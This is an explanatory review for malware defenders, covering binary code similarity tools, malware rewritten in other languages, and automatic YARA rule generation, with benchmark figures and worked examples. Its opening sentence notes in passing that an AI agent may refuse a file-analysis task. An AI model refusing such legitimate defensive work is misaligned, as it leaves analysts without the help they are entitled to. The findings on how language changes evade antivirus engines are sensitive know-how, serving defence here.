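Analysing every new file from scratch takes a lot of work, and an AI agent may refuse the task or misjudge the file. Defenders can avoid repeating this work if software recognises a new file as a changed copy of one already analysed. Most of the old report then still applies, and an analyst has to examine only the differences. The underlying task, called binary similarity, is to measure how likely it is that two pieces of compiled code came from the same or related source code.

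The same technique helps within a single file. Many programs contain library code that appears in thousands of others, and Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* that recognising familiar functions makes a new program quicker to understand.

The best tools are good at recognising code that a compiler has changed. Results on deliberately altered code vary widely between tools, and all the tools do poorly when someone has rewritten the program from scratch.

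### Hashes and graphs

The method that needs the least computation is to compare the files' fuzzy hashes, using a tool such as ssdeep or TLSH. But a different compiler setting can change bytes throughout a program. Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) note in *EXHIB*, a benchmark for comparing functions, that earlier studies found these hashes too sensitive to small changes.

The control-flow graph that a decompiler builds for each function often changes less than the function's bytes do. BinDiff, a comparison tool, simplifies the graphs of two programs and looks for approximate matches. Exact comparison is much harder. *Beyond Embeddings* (2025) explains that some methods had to find one graph inside another, or count the edits that turn one into the other. The computing time for both problems can grow so fast that comparing large collections is impractical.

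### Turning functions into vectors

Newer methods use a neural network to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training adjusts the network to place functions from the same source code close together and unrelated functions far apart. The network processes each function once, and after that the computer only compares embeddings. According to *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019), the first binary similarity method to use embeddings was Genius, which relied on clustering similar pieces of code.

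Gemini (2017) uses a graph neural network. The network starts with a few properties of each block in a function's control-flow graph, such as its number of arithmetic instructions. It repeatedly updates each block's numbers using those of its neighbours, so that they reflect the surrounding structure, then combines them into one vector for the function. HermesSim (2024) uses a different graph, which records how instructions depend on one another and leaves out details that don't affect the result.

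Transformers, the type of network behind language models, process a function's instructions as if they were text. The transformer jTrans also learns where jumps lead, while Trex learns from short records of functions running. Both can turn a function into a vector.

To compare two vectors, most of these tools use cosine similarity:

cosine(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (length of q × length of c)

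A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Suppose a function in a new file has the vector q = (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3. Suppose also that a collection of analysed malware contains three functions.

| Stored function | Vector | Length | Top of the formula | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8 / 9 = 0.89 |
| B | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20 / 21 = 0.95 |
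| C | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0 |

The search returns B, then A, then C. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors, so B comes first even though A is closer to q in a straight line. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

If A is the true match, the search has ranked it second. Recall@1 is the share of searches that rank the correct function first, so this search counts as a failure. Mean reciprocal rank, another common measure, is the average across searches of 1 divided by the correct function's position, so this search would contribute 1/2.

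### How a test can flatter a model

Each extra function in a collection is another chance for a wrong match to rank first, but researchers often search a small pool that always includes the right answer. On a set of common Windows libraries, Saul and colleagues found that cutting the pool to 100 functions could raise a model's score by 53%. Projects in that set ranged from 217 to 74,736 functions. An antivirus company would have to search far more, and Saul and colleagues cite about 20 million programs as the minimum for a practical system.

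A model's training data can also contain functions from its test set. Many earlier studies put some of a program's functions in the training set and others in the test set. Putting each program entirely in one set doesn't fully solve the problem, because programs share libraries. One standard function appeared in more than 783,000 of the 807,133 Windows programs that Saul and colleagues compiled.

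Most studies used a few thousand Linux programs, although analysts most often need to reverse engineer Windows software. Some also limited each search to a particular compiler setting, but analysts usually don't know which setting was used to compile a piece of malware.

The definition of a correct match can greatly change a model's score. Saul and colleagues' model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.73, but this fell to 0.09 when matching functions also had to come from the same project and handle the same types of data.

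Models that did well in earlier tests did much worse under stricter conditions. A graph network that led a 2022 comparison scored at most 0.08 on the same data when it had to search the whole collection. jTrans scored 0.69 on its original test data but 0.10 on 3,095 real malware files, where any function from the same family counted as a match.

Saul and colleagues' model, a small network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.68 on both the malware test and the 2022 data. Its large new training set explains at most part of its lead, because retraining the graph network on the same data barely improved that network's scores.

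### Nine tools and seven million functions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*. They compiled popular open-source projects in 320 ways, varying the compiler, the optimisation level, the processor type, and whether the compiler could copy small functions into the places that call them. This produced 12,453 programs with 7.3 million usable functions. No project appeared in both the training and test sets.

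The researchers compared nine tools on 1,000 searches per test. The table shows recall@1 on programs without copied-in functions. The pool held 10,000 functions in every column except the last. The last two columns mix all the other compiler settings and processor types.

| Tool | What it reads | Different optimisation | 32-bit and 64-bit versions | All settings | All settings, 100,000 functions |
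|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEJINA | Decompiled code | 95.8% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| HermesSim | Graph | 94.6% | 97.7% | 88.5% | 83.0% |
| CLAP | Assembly | 83.8% | 25.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GMN | Graph | 64.7% | 76.8% | 45.0% | 32.6% |
| jTrans | Assembly | 56.9% | 5.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PalmTree | Assembly | 42.8% | 2.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini | Graph | 42.1% | 30.3% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
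| SAFE | Assembly | 17.7% | 0.4% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Asm2Vec | Assembly | 0.1% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The assembly-based tools couldn't apply what they had learned about optimisation to programs built for a different word size, which use different register names and ways of addressing memory. DEJINA and HermesSim first convert the code to a more abstract form that hides many of these differences. The researchers made DEJINA themselves by training an existing source-code model on decompiled functions.

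Even the two leading tools did worse when copied-in functions were included. DEJINA's recall@1 in the all-settings test fell from 90.0% to 84.7%, and HermesSim's from 88.5% to 81.4%. Increasing the pool to 100,000 as well reduced these scores to 77.8% and 75.0%. The researchers had trained most of the tools only on programs without copied-in functions, so different training might recover some of the loss. They did not test obfuscated code.

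They also searched 3.7 million functions from 58 real firmware images for relatives of 54 functions with known security flaws. On average, 56% of HermesSim's first 25 results were correct, and those 25 included 68% of all true matches. Merging its rankings with DEJINA's raised these figures to 64% and 76%, because the two tools read different forms of the code and make different mistakes.

However, only 280 of the 500 correct matches that the researchers inspected still contained the flaw. A new version of a malware program may likewise match an old one closely even though its author has changed a few important lines, so an analyst still has to examine the differences.

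### Different code with the same behaviour

Malware authors also change code deliberately. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered compiled programs without changing what the programs did, then tested whether six models still matched the altered functions to the originals. Recall here means the share of matching pairs that a model recognised.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Share of recall lost |
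|---|---|---|---|
| BinShot | 0.953 | 0.271 | 72% |
| Genius | 0.943 | 0.564 | 40% |
| Gemini | 0.886 | 0.554 | 37% |
| SAFE | 0.782 | 0.509 | 35% |
| Asm2Vec | 0.819 | 0.733 | 11% |
| Trex | 0.905 | 0.831 | 8% |

BinShot had the highest recall before the code was changed and the lowest afterwards, so accuracy on unchanged code did not predict robustness. In another test, its recall fell from 0.972 to 0.036, while no other model's fell by more than 0.07. Precision fell by at most 0.083 in the test shown in the table. The main danger for a defender is therefore that a model fails to recognise a variant of a known program, which then has to be analysed in full again.

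Uhm and colleagues suggest that Trex and Asm2Vec lost less accuracy because they partly capture how code runs. But a model that loses little accuracy may still not be useful. In Shi and colleagues' searches, Asm2Vec almost never found the right function among 10,000.

The two models also lost their advantage in Fan and colleagues' tests, which used code from three public obfuscation tools. Both were among the worst three of nine models, while HermesSim ranked the correct function first every time. Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the output of one of the tools, so HermesSim's perfect score doesn't mean that obfuscation is a solved problem.

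Fan and colleagues also compiled 61 Linux malware projects from public source code. They measured how often a model gives a matching pair of functions a higher score than an unrelated pair. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. Most results on the malware were above 0.9. But the matching functions differed only in how the researchers had compiled them, so the test doesn't show whether the models can still recognise a malware family after its developers rewrite the code.

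All nine models did much worse at matching independently written programs. Fan and colleagues collected solutions to programming-contest problems and treated two solutions to the same problem as a match. HermesSim's score fell from close to 1 on ordinary recompiled programs to 0.70. SAFE scored highest, at 0.86, but no model ranked a correct match first in more than 34% of searches.

One problem was to determine whether a train stops at a given station on a journey between two others. One contestant's program simulated the journey station by station, checking each stop, while another program compared the station numbers in a single condition. Both were correct, but HermesSim rated them as very different. Trex recognised most of the matches involving the first program. Fan and colleagues attribute this to Trex's training on records of running code.

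An AI model that writes a program from scratch based on a description could produce differences of this kind. That may help explain why clustering software left most of Hortea and colleagues' deliberately varied malware versions ungrouped. The contest programs were all written in C, so these results don't cover the further differences caused by switching programming languages.

### What it costs to search a large collection

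Shi and colleagues didn't report how fast their tools were, but Fan and colleagues timed several of the same tools on a server with one graphics processor. On ordinary programs, SAFE took 0.13 seconds to process 100 functions, Gemini 1.2, HermesSim 2.8 and Trex 11.6. The programs in Saul and colleagues' main dataset averaged 200 functions. At that size, processing 515,000 new files a day would take about 33 such servers with HermesSim and two with SAFE.

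These estimates are rough. The times probably exclude the initial disassembly, and HermesSim took 326 seconds per 100 functions on the much smaller malware set. Older tools can be far slower. BSim, which comes with Ghidra, used 24 minutes of processor time per file in Saul and colleagues' tests. At that rate, processing 515,000 files a day would require about 8,600 processors running continuously.

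The software must then compare the new functions with the stored ones. Two programs with 200 functions each have 40,000 possible pairs, and a large collection multiplies that number by millions. *KEENHash* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each program a single fingerprint. The system decompiles the program with Ghidra and uses a language model to turn each function into a vector. It then assigns each vector to one of about 4.2 million groups of similar functions and records which groups occur in the program. The fingerprint is 8 kilobytes, however large the program is.

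KEENHash made 5.3 billion comparisons between programs in 396 seconds. Liu and colleagues estimate that two tools which compare programs function by function would need 56 and 323 days on the same 48 processor cores. KEENHash's grouping was less accurate at matching functions than the better of these two tools, scoring 0.77 against 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

At KEENHash's speed, comparing 515,000 new files with one example of each of the 33,800 families in the VirusTotal data would take about 22 minutes. Comparing one file with all 8.5 billion samples in CrowdStrike's library would take more than ten minutes, and the fingerprints alone would occupy about 70 terabytes. Large systems therefore usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the most promising parts of a collection and occasionally misses the best match.

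These comparison times exclude decompiling the programs and running the language model, which may well take longer than the search. KEENHash also can't handle packed programs unless they are easy to unpack.

KEENHash's advantage over ssdeep, a fuzzy hash that needs little computation, was smaller on malware than on ordinary software. Liu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when related programs appear nearer the top of the results. On two malware collections, KEENHash scored 0.96 and 0.76, while ssdeep scored 0.94 and 0.64. On a collection of ordinary software, KEENHash scored 0.76 and ssdeep scored 0.24. The gap may have been smaller on malware because those collections contained many nearly identical files. On obfuscated programs, one version of KEENHash scored 0.77, while the four older methods scored between 0.06 and 0.35.

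Shared code can also make unrelated programs look alike. The standard Linux utilities for copying files and creating links share about 72% of their functions. *DERED* (2026) states that methods for finding libraries often can't tell real reuse of a library from a misleading resemblance, which leads to false alarms. A system that matches whole programs has to give more weight to unusual functions, or it may assign a harmless program to a malware family because both contain the same library.

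### Whether language models do better

DEJINA and KEENHash show that models trained on source code can also produce good vectors from decompiled code. *Transforming Generic Coder LLMs to Effective Binary Code Embedding Models* reports that general coding models can mostly detect similar binary code without special training.

Language models beat graph networks in some tests but not in others. *Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared CLAP, a language model trained on plain-language descriptions of code, with HermesSim, a graph network, on functions compiled at different optimisation levels. In searches of 8,192 functions, CLAP ranked the right one first 74.4% of the time and HermesSim about 65.5%. Shi and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, with 83.8% for CLAP and 94.6% for HermesSim. The two studies used different programs and training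 data, so neither result shows which approach is better in general.

Zhou and colleagues then used CLAP to train HermesSim further. In a check of 3,000 searches, CLAP had failed to rank the correct functions higher 47.3% of the time, so they kept only the examples on which it had succeeded. The retrained HermesSim reached 75.0%, slightly above CLAP, while running 107 times faster with 290 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A defender could therefore use CLAP during training and HermesSim for daily searches.

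Language models can also check the candidates that a faster tool has found, as *Advancing Binary Code Similarity Detection via Context-Content Fusion and LLM Verification* proposes. Shi and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that this works. It could save a lot of labour, since their three experts had spent more than 300 hours checking over 10,000 functions by hand.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (2026) objects that language models used as judges can give different answers to the same question. This matters more for a chat model giving a verdict than for an embedding model, which normally produces the same vector for the same input. Fan and colleagues left language-model methods out of their benchmark, partly because the models might have seen the test programs during training, so it is unclear whether these methods would do better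 on the independently written programs on which the other tools failed.

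## What happens when the same program is written in another language?

Similarity tools failed to match the independently written programs even though all of them were in C. An attacker can also translate a malicious program into another language, as the APT36 group did with its daily variants, and a language model can do most of the translation. The translated program can cause the same harm as the original, but its compiled code is almost entirely different, and analysts may have few tools for reading it.

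### One function in two languages

This C function counts the spaces in a piece of text:

```
int count_spaces(const char *text) {
    int n = 0;
    while (*text != 0) {
        if (*text == ' ') n++;
        text++;
    }
    return n;
}
```

Here is the same function in Go, a language that Google introduced in 2009:

```
func countSpaces(text string) int {
    n := 0
    for i := 0; i < len(text); i++ {
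        if text[i] == ' ' { n++ }
    }
    return n
}
```

The C and Go functions both return 2 for "two red teapots". In C, a zero byte marks the end of the text, so the function needs only the text's starting address and reads until it finds the zero. Go stores the text's length instead, so its function needs both the address and the length. The languages also have different calling conventions, the rules for where a function finds its inputs. On 64-bit Windows, C puts the address in a part of the processor called RCX, while current versions of Go put the address in RAX and the length in RBX.

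Many analysis tools rely on the conventions of C. Zhang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond C/C++* that tools often locate text by looking for the zero at its end, which doesn't work for programs written in Go. They add that in Rust, a value that holds text can have the same memory layout as one that holds either text or nothing. When a program copies the first into the second, most tools wrongly conclude that the two have the same type.

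Languages also handle errors differently. A C function often reports failure by returning a special number, such as −1. Go functions usually return a separate error value, which the calling code checks. Rust adds its own checks, such as whether a program is reading past the end of a list. *RustAssure* (2025) gives the example of a function that adds 40 to a number in both C and Rust. The Rust version had extra steps to detect a result too large to store, so an automatic comparison treated the two additions as different.

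The largest difference is usually in code that the programmer didn't write. Many languages need a runtime, supporting code that does jobs such as freeing unused memory. C programs can use the operating system's copy of much of their supporting code, while Go and Rust programs usually include their own, along with any libraries they use. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT Enhancing Rust Malware Analysis Through Pattern Matching* (2025) compares two versions of a small program that downloads a file. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and was under 20 kilobytes, while the Rust version had almost 10,000 functions and was over 3 megabytes. Much of that gap exists because the C++ program loaded its libraries from separate files, but Microsoft used the default settings for both, so analysts can expect similar gaps in practice.

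### What stays the same

A translated program still has to call the operating system to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. If the attacker keeps the same server, the program must also send messages in the format the server accepts. It needs the same configuration, such as the server's address and any encryption keys, and it normally carries out the same steps in the same order. A sandbox report on the translation should therefore resemble the report on the original, although the new runtime may add some activity.

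Attackers often rewrite malware in another language but change little else. *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the espionage group APT28 rewrote one of its tools in a new language in 2019 but kept many of its methods, including its way of breaking in. Several ransomware groups have also moved their programs to newer languages.

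Part of a signature can still match after a program is rewritten in another language. A translated version of the program that the toy YARA rule detects might still contain the text "marmalade.cfg", because a file name consists of the same characters in any language. But if the rule's byte pattern came from compiled instructions, the new version would almost certainly lack it. The rule requires that pattern, so it would no longer match.

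### A hundred files from 39 languages

Apostolopoulos and colleagues measured how much a program's language affects antivirus detection. They wrote two simple, well-known malicious routines in 39 languages and used 50 compilers and packaging tools to produce 100 Windows files, without disguising the code. On VirusTotal, the overall detection rate was 6% for the first routine and 21.7% for the second. Of the 50 files containing the first routine, 32 had fewer than five detections, including 13 with none.

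Unfamiliar languages explain only part of these results. Even in C, the language that engines cover best, at most 31% of engines flagged the first routine. For the second routine, 30% to 70% of engines flagged the five C files, depending on the compiler. Some detections may also have been correct only by chance, since the engines sometimes gave only a generic label, and one labelled a non-Python file as Python malware.

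The files did the same things but had very different structures. The number of functions per file ranged from 6 to 81,793. One operation took five instructions in C and more than 100,000 in another language. The researchers also tried capa, a free tool that infers what a program can do from its code and text without running it. For the second routine, capa missed the malicious code in nearly the same set of files that few antivirus engines flagged. A rule that describes behaviour can therefore still fail if the scanner has to infer that behaviour from unfamiliar code.

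Running the files made them easier to analyze. In the file with the most functions, only 1,717 (about 2%) ran. That is still a lot to read, but an analyst could ignore most of the library code.

The experiment covered only static scanning, so it doesn't show how often products that watch running programs would have stopped the files. It also included no harmless programs in the same languages, so it doesn't measure false alarms. An engine could raise its detection rate by flagging every file in a rare language, but it would also flag legitimate developers' programs.

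The researchers found a similar pattern in 399,043 malicious Windows programs from a public collection. Programs written in less common languages or built with less common compilers tended to have fewer detections, both when first submitted and at the latest scan. These programs differed in many other ways, so the language may not have been the cause. Most malware was still written in C.

### Separating the author's code from the rest

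An analyst who opens a Go or Rust program needs to know which of its thousands of functions the attacker wrote. Go makes this easier because even a stripped Go binary usually contains a table of function names. The table remains because Go's runtime uses it while the program is running, for example to report where an error occurred, according to the documentation for *unstrip 1.1.0*, a recovery tool. A developer notes in the Go project's issue tracker that the table also records where each function starts and stops, which disassemblers otherwise have to work out.

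In February 2022, the security company Mandiant, now part of Google Threat Intelligence Group, released GoReSym, a free tool that reads this information. Mandiant said that tools for separating a malware author's code from the Go runtime had fallen behind. It built GoReSym from the Go compiler and runtime code, which it extended to handle stripped and some damaged binaries. GoReSym can recover type names, source file paths and the names of packages, which are Go's units of code. Package names are especially useful because they distinguish Go's standard code from the malware author's. If the malware author has replaced the names with meaningless ones, an analyst may still learn where the functions begin and end.

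Rust has no equally convenient table, so Microsoft's RIFT identifies library code by rebuilding it. RIFT searches the binary for traces of the compiler version and the names and versions of the libraries. It then downloads the same compiler and libraries, compiles the libraries, and makes a signature for each library function. IDA Pro uses these signatures to label matching functions in the malware. Unlabeled functions are more likely to be the attacker's own work.

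These signatures rarely label a function wrongly, but they miss functions that differ slightly from the rebuilt version. RIFT can also search for approximate matches. That search finds more library code and can help even when the exact versions are unknown, but it makes more mistakes and can take several hours. In the RALord ransomware, the signatures identified most of the library and compiler code in the main function. But Microsoft gives no accuracy figures, so this example doesn't show how well RIFT works on Rust malware in general.

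The labels can also help people write signatures for the malware itself by showing which code to avoid. A pattern taken from a popular library would match harmless programs that use the same library.

Complete decompilers for particular languages can help even more. Apostolopoulos and colleagues say that analysts can trivially reverse programs written for Microsoft's .NET with dnSpy, a .NET decompiler. By contrast, Zhang and Zhang report that even IDA Pro struggled to produce readable code for a Rust program that only printed "Hello, World".

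### Putting several languages into one form

Another approach is to convert every program to the same intermediate representation before comparing it with others. The usual choice is LLVM-IR, which compilers for several languages, including Rust, produce on the way to machine code. *Cross-Language Binary-Source Code Matching with Intermediate Representations* (2022) proposes converting source code and binaries to LLVM-IR, turning the results into vectors and comparing the vectors. *GraphBinMatch* (2023) first turns the LLVM-IR into a graph that records how instructions, variables and constants depend on one another.

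A compiler produces LLVM-IR from source code, but an analyst has to reconstruct it from the binary. *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (2024) does this with the RetDec decompiler, so any mistakes by RetDec can affect the comparison. Converting programs to a common form such as LLVM-IR also doesn't remove the checks and library code that each language adds.

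This added code can also make programs in the same language look more alike than they really are. In *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), researchers compared compression programs from different teams using normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the size of file x after compression, and C(xy) is the size of x and y compressed together, then:

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

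Suppose two programs compress to 80 and 100 kilobytes separately, and to 110 kilobytes together. The distance is (110 − 80) / 100 = 0.3. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to about 180 kilobytes together, and the distance would be about 1.

Two teams' programs were unexpectedly similar. Both teams used Rust, while all the other programs were in C or C++. The researchers warn that the resemblance may come partly from Rust's libraries and compiler, not from similar designs. A malware detector that relied on such similarity could group unrelated Rust programs into one family and separate a C program from its Rust translation.

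### Matching programs across languages

Recent tests on source code suggest that models can learn to recognize the same program in different languages. For *CRUSTPairs*, Hejlek, Almeida and Lopes (2026) collected 1,857 programming-contest problems, each with a solution in C and another in Rust. For each of 187 test problems, a model received the C solution and had to find its Rust counterpart among all 187 Rust solutions. The researchers repeated the test after replacing programmer-chosen names, since people often use the same variable names in both languages.

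| Method | Correct match ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Share of that score kept without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 0.03 | Not applicable |
| Counting shared words | 12.8% | 0.21 | 76% |
| UniXcoder, without training for this task | 13.4% | 0.19 | 66% |
| UniXcoder, fully trained for this task | 70.6% | 0.79 | 97% |

UniXcoder is a small model trained on code. Before the extra training, it did no better than a simple count of shared words. Afterwards it relied little on the names, which is encouraging because compilers usually remove them. On the quarter of pairs whose structures differed most, it scored 0.55 with the names and 0.61 without them, probably because a shared name was often a coincidence.

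Binaries are likely to be harder than source code. The tools that Fan and colleagues tested did far worse on compiled contest programs, even though the researchers had trained most of them on such programs. The two tests used different models and collections, so the gap may not be entirely due to compilation. Hejlek and colleagues also left library calls and text intact, and the solutions were short, with a median of 516 characters in C.

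Larger language models can compare source code in different languages without special training. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, gave nine models pairs of contest programs in C++, Java and Python, and asked whether both programs in each pair would always produce the same output. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, did best overall. It recognised 81–85% of equivalent pairs in different languages and 80–84% of those in the same language, so changing the language made almost no difference.

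Problem difficulty mattered much more. In pairs written in the same language, o4-mini recognised 83% of equivalent programs for the easiest problems but only 54% for the hardest. It also wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs for the easiest problems and 33% for the hardest. When the researchers ran 900 comparisons three times each, the model changed its answer in 18% of them. Some of the smaller models answered "yes" to almost every pair.

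A program may gain or lose features when it is translated into another language. The two versions would then not be equivalent, but most of the old analysis could still apply. A malware analyst would therefore usually ask how much of that analysis still applies, rather than whether the versions are equivalent.

### Whether the handicap will last

Some of the disadvantage comes from missing tools, which defenders can build. A tool like GoReSym takes effort to write, but it then works on many Go programs, whoever wrote them. It also needs maintenance as languages and compilers change, but defenders do most of the work once per language rather than once per variant.

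AI agents may reduce the need for such tools. In SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues gave every agent general tools such as Ghidra and radare2, but the standard kit didn't include GoReSym or RIFT. Most models did worse on Rust and Go than on C. But GPT-6 Astra, whose scores exclude the games, scored highest on Go and lowest on C.

Spence and colleagues also found that the four strongest models did almost equally well whether a binary contained its libraries or loaded them from separate files. The thousands of extra functions in a binary with built-in libraries can add hours to a human analyst's work, but they apparently cause these models little trouble. This suggests that built-in libraries, one of the main difficulties with Go and Rust malware, will matter less as agents take over more of the analysis.

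Rarer languages are a harder case for defenders. The four languages in SRE-Bench all have plenty of public code for models to learn from. Models have seen less code in rarer languages, which should make them worse at both writing and analysing malware in those languages. But an attacker can run the translated program to check that it works, while a defender has no source code to check the analysis against.

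Researchers have begun looking for ways around the shortage of examples. *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026) studies small models that turn machine code into Dart, a language used mainly for mobile and web apps. It compares how well these models learn from artificial Dart examples and from real code in Swift, a related language. If training on a related language works well, defenders won't need a large collection of programs in every language attackers might use.

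## How are YARA rules generated automatically, and how good are they?

Once analysts understand a new program, they still have to turn what they know into a detection rule. Writing a YARA rule by hand can take from a few minutes to more than an hour, so researchers have built tools that generate rules from samples. The generated rules can match most files that resemble the samples they were generated from. Their false positive rates range from zero in some tests to more than half of the harmless files in others. None of the studies in this section tested whether a generated rule catches variants that attackers make after the rule's release.

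### From samples to a rule

Most generators group samples that seem to belong together, extract text strings or byte sequences from each group, and discard those common in harmless software. They then combine the rest into a condition and test the rule.

Suppose a generator receives three malware samples, A, B and C, and four harmless files: a recipe program, a game, a calculator and a text editor. It keeps a string only if it appears in at least two of the malware samples and at most one of the harmless files.

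| String | Samples with the string | Harmless files with the string | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "connection timed out" | A, B, C | Recipe program, game, text editor | Discard |
| "id-77402" | A | None | Discard |
| "plum.dat" | A, B | Recipe program | Keep |
| "goose lantern" | B, C | Game | Keep |
| "quilt=42" | B, C | Game | Keep |

The generator then has to decide how many of the three remaining strings a file must contain.

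| Condition | Samples matched | Recall | Harmless files matched | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `any of them` | A, B, C | 100% | Recipe program, game | 50% |
| `2 of them` | B, C | 67% | Game | 25% |
| `all of them` | B | 33% | None | 0% |

Each stricter condition removes one false alarm but also misses one more sample. A stricter filter wouldn't help, because discarding every string that occurs in any harmless file would leave only "id-77402", which identifies only sample A.

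Four harmless files are also far too few to show that a rule is safe to use. If a rule matches none of n harmless files, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore requires testing the rule on about 3,000 harmless files and getting no matches.

### yarGen and AutoYara

An early generator, yarGen, scores the strings in a file by how useful they are likely to be and selects among them with rules of thumb. Its developers recommend treating the output as a starting point for a human analyst. *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2020) tested yarGen on 184 malware families and found that many of its rules matched nothing. The rules generally weren't usable until yarGen had 128 samples of a family, more than most analysts would have.

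The researchers' own tool, AutoYara, uses sequences of 8 to 1,024 bytes from anywhere in a file. It discards sequences that are mostly padding, and it uses Bloom filters to discard common sequences. A Bloom filter is a compact list that quickly shows whether an item is probably on it. The researchers built the filters from 600,000 files, half of them malicious.

It combines the remaining sequences by biclustering. Biclustering takes a table with a row for each file and a column for each byte sequence, and looks for blocks, which are groups of files that share a set of sequences. In the toy example, samples B and C form a block with "goose lantern" and "quilt=42". A file matches a block if it contains enough of the block's sequences, and it matches the rule if it matches any block. Requiring several sequences limits false alarms, and having several blocks lets one rule cover a varied family.

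Raff and colleagues ran AutoYara's rules for 20 families on more than 90 million VirusTotal files from a 90-day period and checked up to 50 matches per rule. For 11 families, every match they checked was correct. For six others, each rule matched at least 10,000 files, and almost none of those they checked belonged to the right family. They could measure only precision, because they didn't know how many members of each family the rules had missed.

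They also compared AutoYara with three analysts on 24 malware families that the security company Elastic needed to detect. Elastic considered a rule potentially useful only if its false positive rate was at most 0.1%, and AutoYara met that limit for 22 of the families. The averages below come from the published results for each family.

| Rule writer | Families | Average recall | AutoYara's recall on the same families | Average time per rule |
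|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst new to YARA | 24 | 63% | 60% | 27 minutes |
| Expert analyst | 17 | 83% | 64% | 10 minutes |

AutoYara took less than two minutes per rule, much faster than a beginner. Its rules were about as good as the beginner's but clearly worse than the expert's. Raff and colleagues suggest using its rules where they are good enough, so that analysts can spend their time on harder families.

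### How the grouping affects the rules

Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoPYara* that AutoYara's published results left out groups of files for which it produced no rule. They tested it on about 71,000 malicious and 22,000 harmless Windows files that an antivirus company had collected from customers in the United States, Brazil and Japan over eight years. Average recall across only the groups for which it produced a rule was between 67% and 90.5%, depending on how they grouped the files.

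Counting the failures changed the results greatly. A generator can become outdated, just as its rules can. AutoYara's original filters came from a 2017 collection and didn't suit these files. Rebuilding the filters raised average recall for one way of grouping by 81.5 percentage points, so recall can't have been above 18.5% before.

AutoPYara, the researchers' improved version of AutoYara, changes how the tool divides a group of files into blocks. AutoYara starts from random positions and tends to use too few blocks. AutoPYara chooses its starting positions based on file similarity and estimates the number of blocks from earlier results for the same family. For one group of 613 files, AutoYara wrote a rule that required 16 of 17 byte sequences and matched 515 files. AutoPYara's rule for the same group needed only five sequences.

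In another test, the tools generated rules from three-quarters of each group of files, and the researchers used those rules to scan the remaining quarter. AutoPYara's recall was about 10 percentage points higher than AutoYara's, but how the researchers had grouped the files affected false alarms much more than the choice of tool did.

| How the researchers grouped the files | Average group size | False positive rate, AutoYara with rebuilt filters | False positive rate, AutoPYara |
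|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep fuzzy hash | 4–5 files | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| J-SDhash fuzzy hash | 4–6 files | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Family names from VirusTotal | 39 files | 20.4% | 54.3% |

Files with the same family name may have little code in common. A rule that covers them all then has to use very general byte sequences, which harmless programs are likely to contain too. AutoPYara did worse than AutoYara here because it was better at finding what such varied files shared.

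Even 1% is ten times Elastic's limit. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers used their harmless files to build the filters and don't describe a separate set for counting false alarms.

Grouping files by similarity also limits how much work the rules save. ssdeep produced between 8,588 and 8,874 groups, depending on how similar the files had to be, and each group needed its own rule. At least about 28,000 of the 71,000 files weren't similar enough to any other file to join a group, so an analyst would have to deal with them separately.

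### Rules written by a language model

AutoYara can count how often a byte sequence occurs, but it can't distinguish an attacker's server address from a leftover error message. A language model often can, and it can explain its choice to an analyst, but it can also write a rule that looks plausible and doesn't work.

In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) present RuleLLM, which generates rules for detecting malicious Python packages, bundles of code that programmers download from public collections. These packages contain source code, which is easier for the model to work with than binaries.

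RuleLLM groups similar code and splits it into blocks short enough for the model to process. The model drafts each rule from what several similar blocks have in common. It then checks its drafts against its own written analysis and merges those that overlap. A compiler tests each rule's syntax and returns any errors, which the model has up to five attempts to fix.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested the system with and without some of these steps.

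| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| With compiler feedback | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| With compiler feedback and short code blocks | 81.9% | 90.0% |
| Complete system, which also merges rules | 85.2% | 91.8% |

Compiler feedback accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that basic syntax errors were the model's biggest problem. The complete system produced 452 YARA rules and 311 rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code.

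The precision figure obscures a high false positive rate because the collection contained 1,633 malicious packages and only 500 legitimate ones. The published rates imply that the rules flagged about 260 of the legitimate packages, or roughly 52%. If only 1% of packages were malicious, fewer than one in fifty alarms would be correct.

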